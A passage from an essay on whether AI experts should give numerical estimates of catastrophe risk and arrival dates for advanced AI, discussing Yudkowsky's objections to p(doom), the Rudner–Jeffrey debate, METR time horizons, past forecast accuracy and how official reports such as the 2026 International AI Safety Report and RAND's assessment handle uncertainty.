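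Yudkowsky made a separate case against p(doom) in a 2025 thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He argues that the danger depends on what people do about it, so he wants probabilities conditional on a course of action. He also argues that two people can give the same number for completely different reasons, and that most people haven't had the training to express such a belief meaningfully as a number. He suspects that forcing a rough intuition into a number may damage the intuition, so he doesn't force himself to do it. Harford has a similar complaint about forecasts used as conversation, calling them "a kind of cognitive snack food".

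Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their p(doom), because the answers could be more informative. Two people who both say 20% may think they agree until one proposes safety tests before each release and the other proposes a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. One commenter asked whose policy he had in mind, since a treaty is very different from a company's rules. Another pointed out that any policy leaves some chance of extinction, so the answer depends on whether "prevent" means reducing that chance to 10% or to 1%.

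A commenter who thinks about how to prevent an AI takeover said it would be crazy never to give an overall estimate. He needs rough probabilities to choose where to work, because a plan that suits a responsible company with a three-year lead over its rivals may be useless in a close race. He agreed that p(doom) is ambiguous and wanted separate figures for takeover and extinction. Another defender of estimates said numbers make beliefs clearer and easier to check against each other.

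Hickman's essay contains an accidental example of such a check. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack big enough to shut down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because

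0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001.

The futures with an attack would by themselves contribute a probability of one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, so she probably meant to write one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written, without numbers, that the sceptic thought the danger negligible and would become more concerned after an attack.

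Much of Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom) is to asking for a single figure with no conditions attached. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the milder view that a single extinction probability can be informative if it comes with a clear time horizon, definition, evidence and assumptions about how people use AI. An expert could also give the conditional estimates Yudkowsky wants, such as one figure with a treaty and one without. Conditional estimates would not address his other claim, that putting numbers on intuitions makes people think worse, but he offers little evidence for it. A commenter who had often seen him make the claim had never found a longer defence of it.

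### Rudner and Jeffrey on the scientist's job

Philosophers of science had a more general version of this argument in the 1950s, over whether scientists should tell people what to believe or only how probable it is. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. He would demand much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. He also wondered what probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they tested the first atomic bomb, given the possibility of an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought in those terms at all.

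Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor will give it to a child only if the chance of contamination is below 1 in 1,000,000, while a vet will give it to a pet monkey if the chance is below 1 in 1,000. A laboratory puts the chance at 1 in 50,000. If it calls the batch safe, it misleads the doctor, and if it calls the batch unsafe, the vet needlessly withholds the vaccine. If it reports 1 in 50,000, both can make the right decision. Similarly, an AI researcher who says only that a model is "safe enough" has made one decision for a hospital, an army and a city council, which may be willing to accept very different levels of risk.

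Jeffrey's view seems to give experts a duty to estimate, because a probability is the one thing officials need from them. But he saw serious difficulties with this view. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and he reported that the leading school of statistics at the time thought no number could be justified in many cases. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about AI. Someone who cites Jeffrey to demand a p(doom) has to show that a number can be justified for AI.

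Jeffrey also discussed a way to decide without probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone following the rule would buy the earlier precaution, which costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, if there were any chance of the loss, even one in a billion. Jeffrey called this extreme pessimism, since it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen whatever one chooses, though he allowed that it might suit some decisions. The rule may not give a clear answer for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, so the worst outcome might be equally bad with or without them.

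Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's position three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who concludes that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, so she must have judged the evidence strong enough, which is still a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He still considered Rudner's point one of the most serious objections to his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might defeat it, though he didn't think they would save Rudner's.

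Henschen writes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* that most philosophers in the debate think objections like Jeffrey's can be refuted. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, agrees with Jeffrey about an idealized scientist who follows the rules of probability perfectly. Such a scientist can have a degree of belief without having to accept anything about it. That may be right, but a real expert has to stop collecting evidence at some point and write something down.

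Suppose an expert thinks a risk is between 0.5% and 10%, and an official whose threshold for buying a precaution is 2% insists on a single figure. If she says 1%, he will skip the precaution and people may die, but if she says 5%, he will buy it and may waste the money. Her evidence doesn't favor either figure, so her answer will probably depend on which mistake she thinks is worse, as Rudner would predict. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pressure on forecasters. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure of accuracy, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to give a higher figure. Scientists who fear looking alarmist have a reason to give a lower one. The expert could publish her whole range instead, but she would still have to choose its endpoints.

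Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form their advice has to take. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, for example, an author whose belief is close to 66% but imprecise has to choose between "likely" and "about as likely as not". She may choose the weaker term for fear of overstating the danger, and readers will see only the term.

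Many people still find Jeffrey's division of labour attractive. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* recommends debating probabilities separately from values, so that people can see over time who predicts well and can be open about what they want. Nobody will ever see who predicted extinction well, but people can still be open about what they want. An expert can say "I think the risk is about 3%, and I would ban this even at 1%", and an official who disagrees with her about the ban can still use her 3% estimate.

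If Rudner is right, an expert who refuses to give a number is still making a value judgment, namely that a misleading figure would do more harm than no figure. Refusing may be a good decision, as it arguably was for some of Kent's analysts, but the expert should be willing to explain it.

### Who owes an estimate

A duty on every AI expert to give a probability of catastrophe would be hard to defend. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying that he wasn't very sure of his answer and that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. Most people who work on AI study something much narrower than whether it will end civilization. If all of them had to answer, officials would receive thousands of poorly supported figures. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine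 researchers' answers.

People can also work on a risk without estimating it. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded in 2026, because he didn't know how worried he should be and wanted more people to think about it. He claims no expertise in AI, and demanding a figure from him would achieve little.

Someone who asks a government to impose large costs is claiming that the risk is high enough to justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly expect her to explain her estimate, but they are less convincing when they exempt her opponents. A company that tells a city council that a safety bill is unnecessary is also making a claim about the size of the risk, and it usually knows more about its own systems than the council does. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk needs the same kind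 of support.

Yudkowsky meets much of this demand without giving a number. He predicts in the title of his book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, which puts the risk in that case above any threshold an official is likely to use. The official's decision would be the same whether Yudkowsky privately thinks the risk is 95% or 99%. Readers need his reasons, which he tries to give in the book.

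Advisers have a stronger duty than other experts to give probabilities because they have agreed to inform a decision. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In 2023 he had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. A reader can't tell whether "meaningful" is more or less than that, or how soon "the very near term" is. He was clearer about one case. He told Axios' readers that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. The public may have to accept that level of detail, but his fellow committee members can reasonably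 ask him for odds before they vote on releasing a model.

Institutions are better placed than individuals to meet a general need for estimates. A safety institute or a national academy can question many experts in private, test them on questions with known answers, and publish the range of their estimates and the reasons behind them. No single researcher then has to become known as the person who said 10%. But an official report can make weak guesses look like findings, which is what Kent's analysts feared when they printed warnings in red on their tables. Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for avoiding such misuse on policymakers. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that officials can judge whether the explanation is good enough to act on, but they don't ask them to stop publishing.

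An adviser doesn't always need a precise probability. She may only need to say that the risk is high enough to justify a particular measure. If she can't say that, she can still follow the advice in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and explain which assumptions matter most, which measures would help under most of them, and what evidence would change her mind. She should also say plainly that she can't tell whether the risk is that high, because an official who hears nothing from her may assume she isn't worried.

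## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

An official who takes the risk from AI seriously will want to know how long they have to prepare. A safety law that takes three years to pass and enforce could help a great deal if very powerful AI is ten years away, but hardly at all if it is one year away. Some experts refuse to name a date, just as some refuse to give a p(doom), while company heads, investors and politicians name dates freely. Timelines are easier to check than p(doom) because some of the years people named have already passed.

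### Asking for a date

To get a timeline, survey organizers describe a milestone, then either name a probability and ask for a year, or name a year and ask for a probability. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, people asked for a probability tended to expect the milestone later than people asked for a year.

The organizers then pool the answers, which can produce odd results. Suppose half of a panel is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2080. The average of their curves reaches 50% in 2030 and stays there until 2080, so any date in between could serve as the panel's median.

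The wording of the milestone can matter even more. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Yet the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The researchers asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. By comparison, the date for "every task" moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, and many people considered that a dramatic change in expert opinion.

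Organizers can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 it asked them to predict what share of the panel would judge, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute's report treated these shares as probabilities, and the institute revised it after critics pointed out the mistake. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, even if she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

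### The 2026 forecasts

The same panel has since forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

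The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had also revised its date for superhuman AI.

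Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults on a narrower question, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

| Who answered | When in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the institute's panel | April–May | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
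| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May | The same | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Anthropic staff | August | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
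| US adults | August | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

The panel's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' median is later. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating puts the overall median at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. The early end of the forecast may be more useful to an official. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 0.8 × 25% = 20% overall. An official who hears only "2050" might not realize that the experts saw this much chance of AGI within thirteen years.

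The Anthropic figures are percentages of employees, so they don't measure how sure each one was. If every employee thought there was a 55% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 100% of them might say they expected one.

### How much of the disagreement is real

Some of these forecasts differ because they are about different milestones. A company could prefer AI researchers to human ones years before AI could outperform accountants, lawyers and managers at a reasonable price. So someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI, by the institute's definition, much later without contradicting themselves.

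The AI Futures Project's other milestone is closer to the institute's. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably beat 90th-percentile professionals too, although it might be too expensive to meet the institute's definition, or its developer might not sell it. Those conditions could delay the institute's milestone by a few years, but they can hardly explain why the low end of the AI Futures range is 35% before 2028 when the panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039. The two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

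Polling dates explain some of the difference. In August 2026 the most bullish AI Futures author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November all of the update's authors thought one would likely arrive in 2027. The institute's panel had answered six months before that and might give earlier dates now. But its members seem to change their minds much more slowly. Experts who twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10, raised their average rating only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Even if the panel's median moved five years closer, it would still be in the 2040s.

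The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Someone who expects governments to agree on a pause could accept all of the group's reasoning and still predict a later date.

Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees and the public mostly agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. More than half of the staff thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Experience may explain part of this difference. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Staff may also have joined the company because they expected fast progress, and many will profit if others come to expect it too.

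### What METR's time horizons measure

Many timelines draw on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the fitted chance that the model succeeds is

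1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If b is 1, the model's 80% time horizon is a quarter of h.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours.

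A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models often finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything an employee does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who already knows the code. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

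The horizons are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

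For a forecast, the rate of growth matters more than the current level. Suppose someone wants to know when the time horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. From 27 hours that takes

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings.

At 3.6 months per doubling, it happens around September 2027. If the true horizon is only a tenth of 27 hours, it takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds one year. At the older rate of about seven months per doubling, the date is mid-2028 starting from 27 hours, or 2030 starting from a tenth of that.

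But this calculation assumes that AI improves as quickly on other work as it does on the test. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours at most on the company's own work, far below METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with Naam's own estimates of the same models' METR horizons. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones, and he argues that the gap is growing. If he is right, the gap adds more time to the forecast every month. He acknowledges some objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. OpenAI's models were also improving fast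 on its own research tasks, up from 23% in March to the reported 46%.

Success is hardest to measure on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next also requires judgment, and it might delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher until long after AI can write all of the code.

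Forecasters who use time horizons know about these problems. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon would be enough to automate a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. According to the METR note, changing one uncertain setting in their model, the rate at which growth in the horizon accelerates, could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

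### Who declines to name a date

In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he doesn't give timelines. He was criticizing a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, that used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. The report's median date for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount an AI program will need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and concluded that computers would match people by about 2010.

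This was an argument against one method, but Yudkowsky also had reasons not to give a date of his own. He called naming particular years a "cognitively harmful sort of activity". He worried about turning intuitions into numbers, as he later did with p(doom), and thought that dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health. He conceded that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. That was useful to readers and looks right so far, though it would be hard to prove wrong before the 2040s.

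Others decline because they don't accept the milestone. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, said in 2024 that she didn't know what AGI meant. This is a reasonable position, since the choice of definition affected the forecasts in the AI Impacts survey, though a survey organizer could address it by asking about a specific ability.

A company can also decline by withholding evidence. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to remove confidential information from the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It estimated that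 AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to forecast a date. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with its most aggressive settings, their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team said they had published quickly, might have made errors, and had no firm explanation for why the model had been wrong.

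This resembles the substitution claim, because the people with the best evidence kept most of it private and outsiders used a summary to produce the forecast that others now quote. But these outsiders specialize in AI forecasting, and their main input came from experts who had seen the evidence. It is hard to say whether their forecast is worse than Anthropic's own would have been, since nobody outside the company can see what Anthropic would have based its forecast on.

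### Company leaders, investors and officials

The best-known early dates come from people who run AI companies or invest in them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though he said it could also take much longer. The same year, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, predicted that AI ten thousand times smarter than people would exist within about a decade. In the first surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

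Company leaders know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen, but they also have strong reasons to sound optimistic. A company that wants to raise billions of dollars for data centres has to convince investors that the AI will be worth the money, and by November 2026 Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public.

A target differs from a forecast, though both are usually given as a year. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company can set a target that it has only a 30% chance of meeting, because an ambitious deadline makes people work faster. It can also move staff and computing power to meet the target. OpenAI itself decided what counted as an intern. Someone who wants a forecast from OpenAI should ask how likely it is to meet the 2028 target and who will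 judge whether it has.

Politicians sometimes repeat AI companies' dates as if they were expert findings. In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in a speech about the EU budget that the Commission had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this "already next year". When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. A group of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim.

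This is the clearest case in AI of an official using a date from people with a financial interest in it. Expert silence did not cause it, because AI Impacts had published its survey of researchers more than a year earlier. Their date of 2047 for AI that could do every task was close to the one von der Leyen said the Commission had abandoned. It is hard to say whether the companies' date was worse, because "approach human reasoning" is too vague to check. Von der Leyen was arguing for an EU budget that could respond quickly to new technology, and she could have done so without a date.

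### Forecasts that have come due

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The institute reported that superforecasters gave this only a 2.3% chance and domain experts only 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI ability in the same tournament, superforecasters gave the eventual results an average probability of about 10%, and AI experts about 25%.

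Yudkowsky also gave a forecast on the Olympiad question. In a discussion with Paul Christiano in late 2021, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky refuses to say when AGI will arrive, but he did better than both groups on this specific question with a deadline. One question is very little evidence, but it suggests that an expert who won't give a general timeline may still give useful forecasts of narrower milestones.

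Experts have been too slow on other mathematical questions. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on their panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was completed with AI. A 60% forecast is not wrong when the event happens, but it matters how much of the 60% the experts expected so soon. If they thought the event equally likely in each of the fifteen years, the chance per year was

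1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%.

The institute's panel also forecast METR's measurements. In spring 2026, experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, while superforecasters gave 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's forecast. Models would soon exceed the other two forecasts as well if progress continued at anything like its recent pace.

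The groups differed much more about when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or five months at METR's latest rate, so a model may well have reached eight hours by October 2026. The public did worst on this question, as the substitution claim implies, but superforecasters did better than the experts.

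Other informed people have also predicted progress too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and in March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. People still wrote most of the world's code that September, though AI's share at Anthropic was much higher. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by about August 2025. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been faster than in earlier years but had not included the large jumps he had considered possible.

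Progress was also slower at first than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November 2026, they and their colleagues thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to grade, but independent grading would be better.

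Cotra's forecasts show how hard it can be to revise a prediction after a surprise. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and at the latest rate of growth it would reach about 35 by the end of December. METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but her original forecast now looks better than her revised one.

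Less informed groups did somewhat worse on questions with checkable answers. The public was slowest to expect longer time horizons, and the Olympiad result surprised superforecasters more than AI experts. Company leaders, who had the most information, often expected progress too early. An official who listened only to the companies would have expected some changes too early, while one who relied on the experts' medians would have expected several important ones too late.

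Forecasters who agree about the pace of AI progress can still disagree about the danger. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when told to assume that AI had outdone people on month-long research projects. But the specialists gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance of over 18%, while the superforecasters put every one below 0.5%. Both groups raised these estimates when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained.

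## Official AI risk reports and alternatives to a single probability

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main joint assessment of AI risk by governments, cites METR's pilot. It quotes the odds that specialists and superforecasters gave for a sharp speed-up in AI progress, but omits their forecasts of extreme events, where the two groups disagreed most.

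The report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. Governments wanted it so that institutions could deal with AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood".

### The 2026 International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They don't give a probability or a date for it. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", and that some experts find it implausible while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about how capable future AI will be, how inclined it will be to misbehave, and how people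 will deploy it.

The official reports cite surveys by AI Impacts and Field to show that experts disagree, but they leave out the surveys' numbers. An official who reads only that opinion "varies greatly" can't tell whether experts' estimates range from 1% to 3% or from 0% to 70%, as the middle 90% did in AI Impacts' survey. The reports could have printed that range without their contributors having to agree on anything.

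Bengio and colleagues never directly explain why they give no figure. The closest they come is listing gaps in the evidence, including a lack of detailed threat modelling and "uncertainty estimation". They also say there is too little evidence to determine whether today's AI abilities would develop into a risk of losing control. These are good reasons for low confidence in any estimate, but an assessment by more than 100 experts was a good opportunity to do some of the missing uncertainty estimation.

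The contributors would have found it hard to agree on a number. Bengio, who chaired the report, and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, have given their own figures for the risk. Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, object to using such figures in policy. Bengio and colleagues at least tell readers that they disagree, whereas Kent's board had hidden a similar disagreement behind the phrase "serious possibility".

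They are much firmer about the present, writing that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require, partly because AI agents cannot work alone for long. They used evidence published before December 2025, when the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people just over two hours. By November 2026, METR's figure had risen to 27 hours, on harder tasks. The judgment may still be true, because an AI would need several other abilities as well. But anyone who quotes it to describe current AI is relying on year-old evidence.

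The report does include numerical forecasts of less alarming things. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. The report also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the last scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say there is little expert consensus on which is most likely.

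These scenarios pose the same problem as the climate scenarios of 2000, because a reader who treats the four as equally likely will infer a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

### RAND's 2024 assessment

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asked RAND researchers to do it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines six hazards, and its summary gives these likelihoods.

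| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcano eruption | 0.0067% a year, or once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates range from negligible to above 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | No figure ("deeply uncertain") |

Over 30 years, the chance of a supervolcano eruption is

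1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰ ≈ 0.2%,

and the chance of a large impact is about 0.0003%. FEMA can therefore see that the eruption is several hundred times as likely as the impact, but it cannot place AI anywhere in the order.

Willis and colleagues say they did not make probabilities their main product because there is little evidence for many of these hazards and AI is entirely new. They doubted that asking experts for estimates would work for such a new risk, and expected to have low confidence in a figure from any source for the foreseeable future. They also thought the six hazards would be hard to compare by probability because they arise from such different processes and the evidence for them differs so much. Robert Lempert, one of the report's authors, had previously objected to single best-estimate probabilities for climate scenarios.

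This is harder to reconcile with their treatment of nuclear war, which also depends on human decisions. They consider its true probability unknowable, yet they published the range of estimates. They could have done the same for AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, most AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Such a range would not have helped FEMA choose a policy, but it would have shown readers how much uncertainty "deeply uncertain" meant.

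The uncertainty affected the advice. Willis and colleagues list ways to improve response and recovery for each of the other hazards, such as evacuation plans for an asteroid impact and stockpiles of food for a nuclear war, but for AI they write that this is "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". FEMA, whose main job is response and recovery, therefore got no such suggestions for the hazard that RAND understood least. Scenarios would have helped the agency more than a probability alone, because it can't plan a response until it has some idea of what the disaster would look like.

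The UK's Government Office for Science had published scenarios of this sort in October 2023, describing five possible versions of AI in 2030 without giving odds for any of them.

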